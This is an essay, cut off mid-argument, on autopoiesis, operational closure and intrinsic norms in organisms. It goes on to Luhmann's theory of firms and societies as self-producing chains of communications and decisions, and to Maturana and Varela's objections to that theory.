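# Self-producing societies and revenue-dependent firms as precedents for self-maintaining AI collectives

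## Self-production, survival and a system's own norms

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of self-production, or autopoiesis, around 1970 to explain what makes a living thing alive. They held that an organism is a system that continually makes its own parts. Later writers extended the idea to societies and companies, which also replace their parts and carry on. We can also ask whether it fits groups of AI agents that keep themselves running. A firm that cannot pay its bills ceases to exist, so extending the theory to firms raises the question of whether solvency is good for the firm itself, much as food is good for an animal, or only for the people who want the firm to exist.

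The answer depends on where a system's norms come from. In this literature, a norm is any standard, moral or not, by which a thing can succeed or fail. An intrinsic norm arises from what a system is and needs. A derived norm belongs to a system only because somebody, such as a designer, owner, member or onlooker, assigns it. Thermostats have derived norms. If someone sets the dial to 20 degrees and the room stays at 15, this is a failure only by the standard of the person who chose 20. The same room would count as a success if the dial were set to 15, and the thermostat is no better or worse off either way.

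Whether anything has intrinsic norms is harder to say. The usual candidate is a living cell.

### The cell and the car

Maturana proposed self-production as the test for life, where biologists had earlier tried reproduction, movement, chemical composition or some feature of metabolism. He explained the test to Bernhard Pörksen in the interview *Sind soziale Systeme autopoietisch?* (2001) ("Are social systems self-producing?"). A cell's metabolism makes molecules that all go back into the network of reactions that made them. Some of them form the membrane, which allows the reactions to continue. Without it, the molecules would drift apart and there would no longer be a separate cell. Matter flows in and out of the cell the whole time, and only the pattern of production is circular.

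The formal definition of autopoiesis in Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) sets two requirements for a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. First, the components must interact and change in ways that keep regenerating the network that produced them. Second, they must make the network a definite unit in space by fixing how far it extends. In the cell, metabolism meets the first requirement and the membrane mostly meets the second. The definition rightly doesn't require reproduction, since a sterile animal such as a mule is still alive.

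Stafford Beer, the British management theorist who wrote a preface to the book, compared such a system to a homeostat, a device that holds some critical variable within limits, as a thermostat does with temperature. In a self-producing system, the critical variable is the system's organizational pattern, and everything else may change. A cell can therefore replace nearly all its molecules and still be the same cell.

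A car makes none of its own parts. Factories make them and mechanics replace them. Its purpose also lies outside it, as an example from Beer shows. Two men push a car up to another car, connect the two batteries with leads, and run the first car's engine hard in neutral. Anyone who thinks of a car as transport will count movement as its output, but here movement goes in and hot radiator water comes out. The men are charging a flat battery, but an observer could not work that out from the car alone. Maturana and Varela call a machine whose product is something other than itself "allopoietic", from the Greek for "other".

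Beer thought the theory destroyed the idea of purpose in nature. In his view, observers attribute purpose to organisms just as they do to cars, and an organism simply keeps its identity. Many of those who later developed the theory have used it to argue almost the opposite.

### Closure, decay and the limits of survival

In 1979 Varela generalized self-production to cover nervous systems and immune networks as well. He kept the circular dependence but dropped the requirement that a system produce its own components. He called what remained "autonomy", and its core is operational closure.

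The simplest case has three processes. A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A. More generally, a set of processes is operationally closed when each of them depends on at least one other process in the set and helps to sustain at least one other. (One has to read this as a condition on a single connected network. Otherwise two unrelated loops, set side by side, would count as one system.)

In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) turn the definition into a procedure. A scientist interferes with one process at a time and watches what happens to the rest. The interference may only alter another process, as a new thermostat setting changes the temperature of a room, or it may stop that process, as unplugging the air conditioner stops temperature regulation. The scientist draws an arrow from one process to another only if stopping the first stops the second, and then looks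 for a set of processes whose arrows lead back into the set. In a cell, an arrow runs from the membrane to metabolism, because catalysts would diffuse away without it, and another runs back, because metabolism supplies the material that repairs the membrane.

A system can be closed in this sense and still depend heavily on things outside it. Plants need sunlight, but the sun is outside the loop because it does not depend on plants. According to Di Paolo and Thompson, whether a system is closed does not depend on the observer. Scientists choose what to measure, and one who never looked at the membrane would miss the loop, but it would still exist.

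Closure alone is too broad a criterion. Di Paolo and Thompson mention cellular automata, computer grids in which each square's state depends on its neighbors. Squares can hold each other in equilibrium and so form a trivial closed network. A crystal is similar because it persists without doing anything once it has formed. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add the condition of precariousness. A process in the network is precarious if it stops or runs down once the rest of the network no longer supports it.

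Precariousness differs from closure because a process supported by the network may also have support from outside it. If the outside support is enough to keep the process going when the network vanishes, the process was never precarious. In a precarious system, every part tends to stop, and the other parts keep it going. Di Paolo and Thompson say that such a system has to "buy time" against its own components. They also doubt that ordinary computation can fully reproduce this condition, and they hold that a computer model of a precarious system is not itself precarious.

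A self-producing system can survive only within a certain range of internal and external conditions, called its viability. The original theory of self-production distinguishes only between a system that holds together and one that falls apart, so it has no way to describe a cell that is still alive but in trouble. To address this, Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added adaptivity, a system's ability to detect that it is nearing the limits of its viability and act to move away from them.

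Adaptivity adds something to self-production. Stapleton and Froese (2015) point out in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* that a self-producing system could in principle sit still in surroundings that supplied everything it needed, and some bacteria that live inside other organisms come close to doing so. If the surroundings become less favorable, a system without adaptivity disintegrates, while an adaptive one can change internally, for instance by bringing a new compound into its metabolism, or move somewhere better.

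### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde combined these ideas into a definition of an agent. They hoped nobody would dispute their starting description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. From this they drew three conditions that they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

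*Individuality* means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, lamp, pen and computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that some things must individuate themselves, and operational closure explains how.

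*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of activity and does more than undergo what happens to it. This condition gave them the most trouble. They considered defining it by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. Statistical measures of influence fail too, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look much the same for most of the way down. Their solution was to let $S$ stand for the state of the agent and $E$ for the state of the environment, and to write

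$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q.$$

The first two equations are symmetrical because agent and environment each change in a way that depends on both, under a set of background conditions $Q$. In the third, the agent's own state alters some of those conditions, $p$, during some interval $T$, which breaks the symmetry. The diver's leg muscles do this when they push off the edge of the cliff and the diver goes from standing on solid ground to free fall. The dive is still the diver's action, even though gravity drives the fall from then on.

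*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by a norm of its own, so that it can fail. Planets cannot fail to follow the laws of motion. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, and yet they answer to no goal, so they are not actions. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
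|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a mother cat warms her kitten, she meets a need of the kitten's own, but she is the one acting. A system can therefore have a norm without acting on it, so evidence that a system has needs is not by itself evidence that it is an agent.

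In their full definition, Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as an autonomous system that adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment according to norms set by its own viability. They deliberately leave metabolism out of the definition, so the system's interdependent processes may be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits.

### How a need might become a norm

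The standard illustration of an intrinsic norm is a bacterium swimming in water where the sugar concentration varies. It tumbles until it happens on a direction in which its exposure to sugar rises. It detects only whether the concentration is rising or falling, and adjusts the rotation of its flagella in response.

The argument that this behavior involves a norm runs roughly as follows. The bacterium's processes run down unless they keep one another going, which takes energy from outside. Only some conditions are therefore compatible with its continued existence, and relative to that existence, more sugar is better than less. The bacterium detects the difference and acts on it, and if it fails it dissolves. Nobody had to assign this standard, whereas somebody had to set the thermostat. Stapleton and Froese draw the same contrast with robots and software "agents", whose existence does not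 depend on what they do and whose success is judged by an outside observer.

Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that an agent's regulation cannot be the job of a built-in controller that follows a fixed rule whatever state the rest of the system is in, because such a controller would be an external constraint located inside the agent. Di Paolo and Thompson report that bacteria often do not steer by such a fixed rule, although researchers assumed for decades that they swim toward nutrients whether or not they are hungry. In some species, chemicals that resemble a nutrient and excite the cell's sensors do not attract the cell if it cannot metabolize them. In those species at least, steering seems to depend on the cell's need and not only on its sensors, so the comparison with a thermostat looks weaker.

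Not everyone who accepts this description of the bacterium accepts the norm. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, start from a candle flame, which consumes wax and needs oxygen, though nobody supposes that it values the oxygen or seeks to preserve itself. Yet a flame is a precarious loop of sorts, since its heat melts and vaporizes the wax whose burning produces the heat. Villalobos and Ward also note that writers on the subject use "autonomy" both for self-government, which implies norms, and for closure, a technical description of how processes depend on one another, which does not. They argue that the circular dynamics of organism and environment, which both camps accept, do not justify talk of purposes and values, but they leave open whether something else might.

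Defenders can reply that the flame lacks adaptivity, since it does nothing about a shortage of wax, whereas the bacterium does something about a shortage of sugar. This is a real difference, but a skeptic will describe the bacterium's detection and swimming as further mechanism, more complicated than the flame's but no more purposeful. Both sides can agree that the bacterium will fall apart without sugar. They disagree about whether it therefore *ought*, by a standard of its own, to get some. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still maintains that it ought to, and writes that in agents norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

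### Why organizations are the natural test

If intrinsic norms come from how a system maintains itself rather than from its biological material, then systems other than cells should have them too. Organizations are the obvious next candidates. Beer was sure in his preface that firms, schools, hospitals and whole countries produce themselves, although he noted that Maturana and Varela would not commit to this. Luhmann later described society as communication that produces communication.

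Like organisms, organizations outlast their members and can die. Stapleton and Froese describe institutions as independent of the people who pass through them. A university can replace every professor and student and remain the same university, much as a cell replaces its molecules. A firm that runs out of money closes, and a political party that nobody joins or votes for disappears.

The test is harder to apply to firms than to organisms because a firm's parts include people, who may want the firm to survive for their own reasons, such as earning wages or protecting investments. A bacterium's molecules have no needs of their own, so any need for sugar must belong to the bacterium.

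## Luhmann's theory of society as communication that produces communication

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) held that people are not parts of a firm, a view that would make firms easier to compare with bacteria. In his theory, a firm consists of decisions, an economy of payments, and a society of communications. People make all of these possible, but Luhmann places them outside the system, in its environment.

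Luhmann came to sociology late. Eva Knodt recounts in her foreword to his *Social Systems* (1995) that he trained as a lawyer and handled war reparation cases for the state of Lower Saxony, reading Descartes and Husserl in his spare time. In 1960 he took a year's leave to study with the American sociologist Talcott Parsons at Harvard, and from 1968 until he retired in 1993 he taught at Bielefeld. *Social Systems*, which appeared in German in 1984, made Maturana and Varela's theory of self-production central to his work. The book is very abstract, and Knodt warns that it provides only the concepts for analyzing modern society, not the analysis itself.

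### Why people cannot be the elements

A social system can outlive all its members. In *The Complexity of Self-reference*, Poli (2010) traces Luhmann's theory to the question of how this is possible, and compares three answers. The Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto thought that a social system continues because its members reproduce. Parsons objected that this turns a social question into a biological one. He proposed that a social system consists of roles, so a family persists as long as people keep acting as parents and children. Luhmann pointed out that a role also has a meaning, which can change, as the meaning of fatherhood has over a few decades. He therefore wanted a unit that carries meaning from one moment to the next.

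The definition of self-production gave Luhmann a further reason to look for a new unit. A self-producing system has to make its own components, but human beings are produced by human bodies rather than by societies. If people are the elements of society, then society does not meet the definition. One can conclude, roughly as Maturana and Varela did, that societies do not produce themselves, or one can look for different elements.

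Luhmann (1986), in *The Autopoiesis of Social Systems*, chose communications as the elements of social systems, rather than living units, conscious units or actions. Excluding actions was a bold step, since much of sociology had started from them. He later explained that theories of action rely on an actor's intentions to link one act to the next, which puts the link inside a person, whereas he wanted the link itself to be social.

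In *Organization and Decision* (2018; German original 2000), Luhmann argues that the concept of self-production leaves open what kind of operation does the producing, which may be biochemical, neural, conscious or communicative. On this view, biology supplied only the first example of a general theory, and calling society self-producing does not compare it to a cell. He concedes that the term entered the study of organizations as an explicit metaphor, but he denies that his own argument rests on metaphor or analogy.

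Luhmann did not think people were unimportant, either. Lehmann's *Luhmanns Liberalismus* quotes a 1997 passage in which Luhmann writes that society can do without any particular person, but that communication would be impossible without consciousness, brains with a blood supply, life and a moderate climate. "Environment" here means only that something is not an element of the system, though the system may still need it.

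### What a communication consists of

Suppose a bakery assistant tells a customer that there is no rye bread left. Luhmann breaks this event into three selections.

*Information* is what she tells the customer, selected from other things that might have been the case. Her remark informs him only because there might have been rye bread. Luhmann concludes that information does not exist in the world ready to be collected.

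*Utterance* is her telling him in a particular way. She could instead have hung up a sign or let him find out from the empty shelf.

*Understanding* happens when the customer distinguishes what she said from her saying it, and so takes her to be telling him something. If he wrongly suspects her of keeping the last loaf for a friend, he has still understood in Luhmann's sense, because he has made that distinction. Grothe-Hammer (2022), in *The Communicative Constitution of the World*, adds that even someone who finds a remark unclear has understood that there was a remark.

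A communication exists only when information, utterance and understanding are all present. A falling tree doesn't communicate, because an onlooker has no utterance to distinguish from the information that it fell. Words that someone speaks to a wall at home have no social meaning as long as nobody else takes them up. Grothe-Hammer therefore assumes that communication requires at least two human beings, which matters to anyone who wants to count machines as communicators.

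The selections also explain why one communication leads to another. Nobody can look into the customer's head to see whether he understood, but his next remark can show it. He might take up the information by asking whether there will be more bread at noon, or take up the utterance by telling the assistant that she needn't be so short with him. Either way, he treats her remark as a communication, and in doing so produces a new one that somebody can take up in turn. Luhmann describes a remark about the bread as reference to something outside the communication, and a remark about her tone as the communication's reference to itself. Every communication allows both kinds of reply, so there is always something to say next.

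Understanding does not include agreement. Once the customer understands what the assistant told him, he can accept it, reject it, or change the subject, which is also a response. Luhmann thought that this choice exists only because of communication, has no counterpart in nature, and keeps social systems going. In his view, quarrels continue a social system as well as harmony does, and a system designed to produce consensus would soon end because once everyone agreed, there would be nothing left to say.

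### In what sense communications produce communications

A communication is over as soon as it has happened, whereas a molecule in a cell lasts for a while, so a social system made of communications has to replace all its elements constantly. The replacements can't be copies, since a conversation in which everyone repeated the last remark would make no progress. Luhmann even claimed that self-production is easier to recognize in society than in cells, arguing that nothing in the environment could supply suitable new elements fast enough.

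This shows that communications need a constant supply of successors, but not that earlier communications produce them. The obvious source is the people who speak. Luhmann's answer depends on a weak sense of "produce". He meant that the system makes each new element by drawing on its earlier ones, not that it contains all the causes of its own continuation. He remarked that no theory of causes could accept that stronger claim, except about God. The customer's mind, voice and appetite all contribute to the question about noon, but the question is possible only because of the earlier remark about the rye bread, which gives it its meaning and its place in the conversation.

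Maturana and Varela disagreed with Luhmann mainly over whether communications produce other communications. A chemical reaction in a cell makes a new molecule, whereas an earlier remark makes a later one intelligible and perhaps likely. These are different relations, even if both fit the same abstract definition.

### Structural coupling

In Luhmann's view, minds are also self-producing systems, in which thoughts lead to further thoughts. A thought can never become part of a conversation. The assistant may think the customer tiresome, but unless she says so or lets it show, her thought plays no part in their conversation. Conversely, what he says never enters her mind as a ready-made thought, because she hears it and forms her own thoughts in response.

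Luhmann took the term "structural coupling" from Maturana for a lasting relation between two such systems, in which each regularly sets off changes in the other but neither carries out the other's operations. Grothe-Hammer quotes Luhmann's example of a reader who learns that tobacco, alcohol, butter and frozen meat are bad for the health. The reader is now someone who ought to know this, whether or not they believe it. Grothe-Hammer adds that when he worked behind a bar, reading *All Quiet on the Western Front* changed how he talked to people there, though he doubts that any observer could have traced a particular remark back to the novel.

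In both cases the communication triggers a change but doesn't determine what the change will be. Grothe-Hammer describes human behavior as neither determined nor random, and he sees this as the source of new meaning in society. People also provide most of society's memory. The remark about the rye bread is gone within seconds, but it can affect next week's conversation if somebody remembers it or wrote it down.

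The coupling between minds and communication raises a problem for anyone who wants to combine Luhmann with the later biological theory. Di Paolo and Thompson test for operational closure by considering whether stopping one process would stop another. If all human thinking stopped, communication would stop too, and a child who never took part in communication would hardly develop an ordinary human mind. By that test, there is a good case that each depends on the other, which would put minds and communication inside one network.

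Luhmann can exclude minds because, unlike Di Paolo and Thompson, he defines closure by which operations can connect with each other. For example, a remark can answer another remark, but an unexpressed thought cannot. Luhmann says explicitly that his concept of closure leaves causes aside, and he gives the brain as an example of a closed system that depends heavily on its blood supply. Evidence that firms depend on people therefore does not count against his theory. Likewise, showing that decisions follow decisions would not establish closure in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense.

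### Society, economy and organization

Luhmann applied the same scheme at several scales. Society is the largest system because it includes all communication. He thought there was only one society, since communications now connect, directly or indirectly, across the whole planet. The economy and organizations are systems within society, each with its own kind of element.

| System | Element | How one element leads to the next |
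|---|---|---|
| Society | Communications | Someone takes up an earlier communication by replying, asking or refusing |
| Economy | Payments | Whoever receives a payment can use it to pay someone else |
| Organization | Decisions | A decision settles one matter and leaves others to decide |

According to Luhmann and his followers, modern society divides its communication into about a dozen domains, including the economy, politics, law, science, religion and art. These are kinds of communication, not places or groups of people. Grothe-Hammer gives the example of a dinner table, which people can discuss as a purchase, as a piece of design or as a possible legal problem if the wood came from the wrong forest. They can switch between these within a single conversation.

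Luhmann's account of the economy in *The Economy of Society* (1988) centers on the payment, which presupposes earlier and later payments. Bohn explains in *Monetary Inclusion and Exclusion* that a payment depends on later ones because a seller accepts money expecting to spend it again, on anything and with anyone. If nobody would ever take a coin again, handing it over would not be a payment. Bohn also describes how the economy first separated itself from politics and family through property, which divides people into owners and non-owners of each good. Money then added the distinction between paying and not paying, and made property much easier to transfer.

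Economics textbooks often show goods flowing in one direction and money in the other. In his introduction to Luhmann's *La economía de la sociedad* (2017), the Spanish edition of the 1988 book, the translator Aldo Mascareño points out that Luhmann replaced this picture with a circulation of the ability and the inability to pay. The recipient of a payment gains the ability to pay, and the payer loses it and has to get it back from somewhere. Each payment thus enables one further payment and creates a need for another. Credit can restore an ability to pay that has run out, and Bohn argues that access to it, more than wealth, puts a person at the center of the modern economy. (That thesis is hers and not Luhmann's.)

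Organizations consist of decisions, which Luhmann treats as communications that convey that things could have gone otherwise. This differs from the usual view of a decision as something that happens in a person's head before they announce it. "I am going to employ candidate A and not candidate B" conveys what the speaker has rejected as well as what they have selected, whereas "I love you" ordinarily conveys only what they have selected.

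A decision of this kind is fragile because it points to an alternative, and people can object that the alternative was better. If someone in a group of friends announces a decision about where to eat, the others can ignore it. In an organization, ignoring a decision counts as a decision as soon as anyone makes an issue of it, and then someone has to decide what to do about that. According to Grothe-Hammer, this is how organizations make decisions stable enough for others to build on. He thinks modern medicine and air travel would be impossible without it.

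### A hiring decision and a loaf of bread

The bakery with no rye bread left has an owner, a baker and a shop assistant. In spring the owner decides to open on Sundays as well. Somebody now has to bake on Sundays, and the owner decides to look for a second baker instead of giving the first one longer hours. Two people, Ana and Ben, apply, and the owner hires Ana.

Ben remains visible in that decision as the rejected alternative. When Ana burns a batch of rolls in her first week, the assistant can remark that Ben had more experience, and the owner can defend or reconsider the choice. Mostly, though, the bakery builds on the decision. Someone has to settle which shifts Ana works, whether she gets a key and whether she may change the recipes. Luhmann calls a decision that later ones take for granted a "decision premise". Hiring someone creates a premise about personnel. The bakery's other premises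 include who reports to whom, as well as rules and goals, such as selling bread at half price after five o'clock.

People have to interpret rules to apply them. The assistant, for example, must decide whether "after five" includes a customer who joined the queue at four minutes to. Each time she decides, she confirms the rule or shifts it slightly. If she stops giving the discount, the owner can treat this as her decision and must then enforce the rule, change it or let the matter go. Ana's lateness on a Monday can also be treated as a decision, although she may simply have overslept. Luhmann counts premises that nobody decided on as the organization's culture. For example, nobody decided that the staff should share the leftover pastries on Saturdays, but they plan their shifts around it.

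Ana and the owner will both leave the bakery one day. Each departure will require a decision about a successor, and that decision will draw on earlier ones about shifts, recipes and pay. In Luhmann's terms, the bakery is this chain of decisions, and the ovens and the people who use them belong to its environment.

A customer pays four euros for one of Ana's rye loaves. She has the money because her employer paid her wages, and her employer could do so because its own customers had paid. The bakery takes the four euros because the mill and the staff will accept them in turn, and the mill will then pay a farmer. The customer has four euros less to spend until she receives her next wages. Neither the loaf nor her hunger is an element of the economy in Luhmann's sense, though her hunger gives her a reason to pay.

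Only some events belong to both chains. When the bakery buys rye flour, the order is a decision in the bakery's chain and the purchase is a payment in the economy's. Grothe-Hammer explains this overlap by noting that different listeners can understand the same utterance in different ways. In his example, a film director wants to shoot on a yacht with Taylor Swift. The production manager treats this as a matter of cost, while the lawyer sees a series of legal difficulties.

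The customer's four-euro payment is different because she is not a member of the bakery and her choice of loaf is not one of its decisions. Her payment becomes relevant to later decisions as part of the day's takings. Luhmann observes that an organization can treat sales figures as proof that its structures are good. For example, the owner may take higher rye bread sales as proof that hiring Ana was right, when sales rose because the bakery across the street was closed that week.

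The chains can also end separately. If the bakery closes, the customer buys her bread elsewhere and payments continue. The bakery's chain of decisions stops when no decision follows the last one. This may happen after the money runs out, since somebody still has to decide who gets the ovens. Whether the bakery takes in enough to stay open depends on its finances and can't be inferred from the definition of a payment.

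### Norms as expectations

For Luhmann, a norm is an expectation that people keep up even after events have disappointed it, not a description of what is good for a system. Social structures, in his theory, consist of expectations, and people can respond to a disappointed expectation in two ways. Suppose the owner expects the flour delivery at six in the morning, and for a month it comes at seven. If the owner learns from this and expects it at seven from now on, Luhmann calls the expectation cognitive. If the owner still expects it at six, complains to the mill and thinks the driver is in the wrong, the expectation is normative.

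The same sentence can express either kind. "Customers pay for their bread" is a norm because people don't revise it after a theft. A shop assistant who sees a man walk out with a loaf without paying still expects customers to pay.

Luhmann's concept of a norm differs from both kinds of norm that matter for comparing firms with organisms. The bacterium's supposed norm and the thermostat's derived one are both standards for the system itself, while Luhmann's norms are mostly standards that participants in a social system apply to one another's conduct. The driver fails when the flour comes late, and the customer fails when he doesn't pay for the loaf. Such norms are in one sense the system's own, since they arise and persist in its communication, but that doesn't establish whether the system benefits from them.

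A norm can harm the system that maintains it. The staff may hold to the expectation that the bakery never raises its prices, through several bad years, until it has to close. The expectation would still be a norm in Luhmann's sense. Luhmann thinks an organization's descriptions of itself also rest on norms and usually remain controversial, and he warns that too fixed an identity could endanger the system's continued reproduction.

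Luhmann warns that an identity can endanger a system, but he does not conclude that survival is better for the system than its end. He writes that his theory replaces the problem of maintaining resources with that of maintaining the difference between the system and its environment. He also asks what makes it possible to observe an organization, rather than what it needs in order to exist. An observer can tell the bakery from its surroundings only as long as its decisions keep connecting, but nothing in this description makes it a failure if they stop. Someone who believes that firms have intrinsic norms could accept all of it, but would have to find the argument for those norms elsewhere.

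### Whether self-production comes in degrees

In *Organization and Decision*, Luhmann allows that systems differ in how complex they are, but not in how far they produce themselves. Elsewhere he borrowed a comparison from Maturana, that a woman cannot be a little bit pregnant. A bakery usually starts gradually, as somebody bakes for the neighbors, then for a market stall, then rents a shop, but on Luhmann's view it cannot become self-producing little by little.

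Luhmann treats self-production as all or nothing because of his concept of closure. A system either continues through its own operations or it doesn't, and it never operates partly in its environment. Poli likewise describes self-production as a property without degrees. On this view, a neighborhood baker has an organization as soon as one decision takes an earlier decision as its premise. Any later growth, such as more staff or more rules, only adds complexity.

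Gunther Teubner, a German legal scholar, disagreed in the late 1980s, arguing that a legal system can become self-producing in stages. He granted that a single relation is either circular or not, but a legal system contains many relations that can become circular, and they need not all do so at once. In early societies, law is hardly distinct from custom and religion. It gains some autonomy when its rules, procedures, doctrines and rulings are each defined in legal terms. It becomes fully self-producing when these components also produce one another, as when procedures yield rulings and rulings yield new rules. A historian can therefore describe a legal system as growing more autonomous over the centuries.

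A similar argument that self-production comes in degrees can be made from legal systems under pressure. Where bribes, family ties or political orders regularly decide trials, it is hard to maintain that law alone produces law. Marcelo Neves has argued that law in Brazil is in this respect allopoietic, the word Maturana and Varela used for machines such as cars.

Luhmann replied that such cases concern structures. The concept of self-production means only that one operation follows another. How this happens, and under what outside influence, depends on courts, constitutions and much else that varies from place to place. For example, a court that takes bribes still issues rulings, and later rulings still refer to them.

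The reply is consistent, but if self-production is compatible with nearly any structure and nearly any outside influence, knowing that a system is self-producing tells us very little about it. Luhmann accepted this, and wrote that the concept by itself explains nothing empirical and mainly requires changes to other concepts. Teubner's version is more useful for telling a robust legal system from a feeble one, but what his scale measures is less clear, since he agreed that each circle is all or nothing. Perhaps Luhmann and Teubner differ mainly over whether to call the single circle or the whole set of circles "self-production".

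The choice between these views matters for the comparison with organisms. If a system must produce itself to have norms of its own, then on Luhmann's view a firm either fully meets that condition or doesn't meet it at all, while on Teubner's it might meet it in part. Luhmann's view also shares the weakness that Di Paolo found in the original biological theory, because it does not distinguish a system in trouble from a healthy one. For Luhmann, a bakery that makes its decisions in the usual way during its last month of business is as self-producing as it was in its best year.

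## Maturana's and Varela's objections to self-producing societies

Luhmann took the idea of self-production from Maturana and Varela, but neither of them accepted that societies produce themselves. Varela thought societies fail the definition of self-production because they neither make their own parts nor enclose them in a boundary. Maturana objected that Luhmann had left out the people who communicate, which he thought was both mistaken and morally dangerous.

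Maturana and Varela disagreed with each other about societies. They planned a second appendix to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, on social and ethical questions, but Maturana writes in his introduction that they never agreed on its contents, and the book appeared without it. Whitaker (1995), writing in *The Observer #10*, an electronic newsletter about the theory, says that in the 1970s Maturana treated self-production as a general phenomenon that might also occur outside organisms, while Varela looked for a broader concept to cover the other cases. Maturana was therefore at first more willing than Varela to extend the idea, although he later told Luhmann in person that he disagreed with him.

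### Varela on production and boundaries

Varela published his objections in 1979 and 1981, before Luhmann's *Social Systems* appeared. He was arguing against earlier writers who had applied the theory to human institutions, including Beer and the systems theorist Milan Zeleny. In Whitaker's paraphrase, he considered such applications categorically mistaken. One of his arguments concerns production:

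1. A system is self-producing only if the relations that define it are relations in which its components produce further components.
2. The relations that define a society do not produce its components, which are people or animals.
3. Societies are therefore not self-producing.

Societies can seem to produce people because they include parents, and Varela (1979), in *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, accepts that a group of organisms can look self-producing at first. A herd of deer, for example, may keep its size and habits for decades. But the deer form a herd by grazing together and following one another, and these activities don't produce deer. The herd persists because the animals' bodies make their own cells and bear fawns. Becerra and Giordano (2019), in *Sistemas, sociología y constructivismo en el debate entre Maturana y Luhmann*, quote a longer version of the passage from the Spanish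 edition of Maturana and Varela's joint book, which calls a group's apparent self-production incidental to the self-production of its members. In 1981 Varela wrote that it seemed "very farfetched to describe social interactions in terms of production of components".

The longer passage also suggests that self-production is possible in spaces that aren't physical. Maturana and Varela say that a group would be self-producing in a given space if its components came from processes that those same components generate in that space, and that it would be a living thing if the space were physical. Their definition of a self-producing system differs on this point between the English and Spanish texts. The English text, quoted in *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010), describes a unity "in the space in which they (the components) exist", while the Spanish text has "in physical space".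 A reader of the English version can reasonably look for components that aren't physical things, as Luhmann did.

A self-producing system must also make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. Varela held that production gives a system a "topological boundary", which separates inside from outside in whatever space the components occupy, and that animal societies have no such boundary. The citizens of a medieval town build its wall, but the wall doesn't determine who belongs to the town. A merchant who rides out through the gate is still a citizen, and a foreign peddler who comes in does not become one. A molecule that leaks out of a cell, by contrast, is no longer part of it.

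Varela thought that people who call societies self-producing have confused self-production with autonomy, his broader concept. His 1981 definition of an autonomous system repeats the older definition of self-production almost word for word, but replaces "a network of processes of production" with a network of interactions, which makes self-production one kind of autonomy. He suspected that people confuse the two because living things are the examples of autonomy that scientists understand best. In 1989 he made the same complaint about the use of the theory in family therapy.

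Varela allowed that societies might be autonomous, but he did not claim to have shown that any of them is, and showing it would be difficult. Under the 1981 definition, an autonomous system must still specify its own boundaries, "as a cleavage from the background". The left-handed dentists in Europe don't meet this condition, because they form a group only when a statistician groups them. Varela did allow observers inside an autonomous system to take part in specifying it, so human societies can mark themselves off in a way that cells cannot. Citizens do something like this when they vote on who may become a citizen.

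In a 1994 preface, quoted in Sáez Rubilar's *El problema de la autopoiesis y los sistemas históricos*, Varela criticized Luhmann by name. He wrote that a production network and a boundary have fairly precise meanings in the theory, and that it is an abuse of language to call interactions between people such a network or to treat the edge of a human group as a membrane. He thought the word "autopoiesis" was being used in these cases as a metonym, a name borrowed from something related, as when a journalist writes "the palace" to mean the king.

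### Changing the components and the space

Bednarz, a defender of Luhmann, replied in 1988 that asking how a society produces people confuses two domains, because it takes the components from biology and the network from sociology. Human bodies reproduce in the biological domain, which does not preserve a society's structure, and the symbols people exchange in the social domain do not make bodies. Bednarz concluded that if the concept of self-production is to apply to societies at all, social processes must produce social components, and he thought Luhmann's communications were the right ones.

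This is a good answer to the argument about deer and parents, because if society consists of communications, nobody has to show that it produces people. But Varela's argument then applies to communications, since someone still has to show that they literally produce other communications. Whitaker complains that Bednarz never asks whether we should treat societies as self-producing at all, and the complaint seems fair. If theorists choose society's components to make it fit the definition, we learn little from the fit. Luhmann also chose communications because he wanted a unit that carries meaning from one moment to the next, but that reason would hold even if nothing in society were self-producing.

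Luhmann dropped the requirement that a system's boundary be spatial. Becerra and Giordano report his complaint that Maturana never made clear whether "components" means operations or structures. The distinction hardly matters in biology, because molecules last, but it matters a great deal for communications, which are gone as soon as they happen. Luhmann therefore looked for the unity of a social system in the way its events link up over time. He rejected territory as a criterion and listed it among the "epistemological obstacles" to a theory of society. He called society the only system that is really and necessarily closed, because there is no communication outside it, whereas an organism has other organisms around it and a mind has other minds.

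This works for society as a whole, though mainly because the boundary is so easy to draw: society includes all communications and nothing else. It does not help with a bakery, which is surrounded by the communications of customers, suppliers and tax inspectors, so somebody or something has to settle which communications belong to the bakery. Whitaker points out that different observers may draw the line around a social system differently, and he thinks Luhmann treated the identity of such systems as obvious. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to claim that a firm has norms of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues made it a condition of agency that a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, and a firm that exists as a unit only from some observer's point of view would not meet that condition.

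### People have to do the communicating

Maturana's main objection, as he put it to Pörksen in 2001, does not depend on boundaries. It can be set out in three premises:

1. In a self-producing network, components produce components without help from elsewhere, as molecules produce molecules.
2. Communications produce communications only with the help of living people.
3. Luhmann places those people outside the network.

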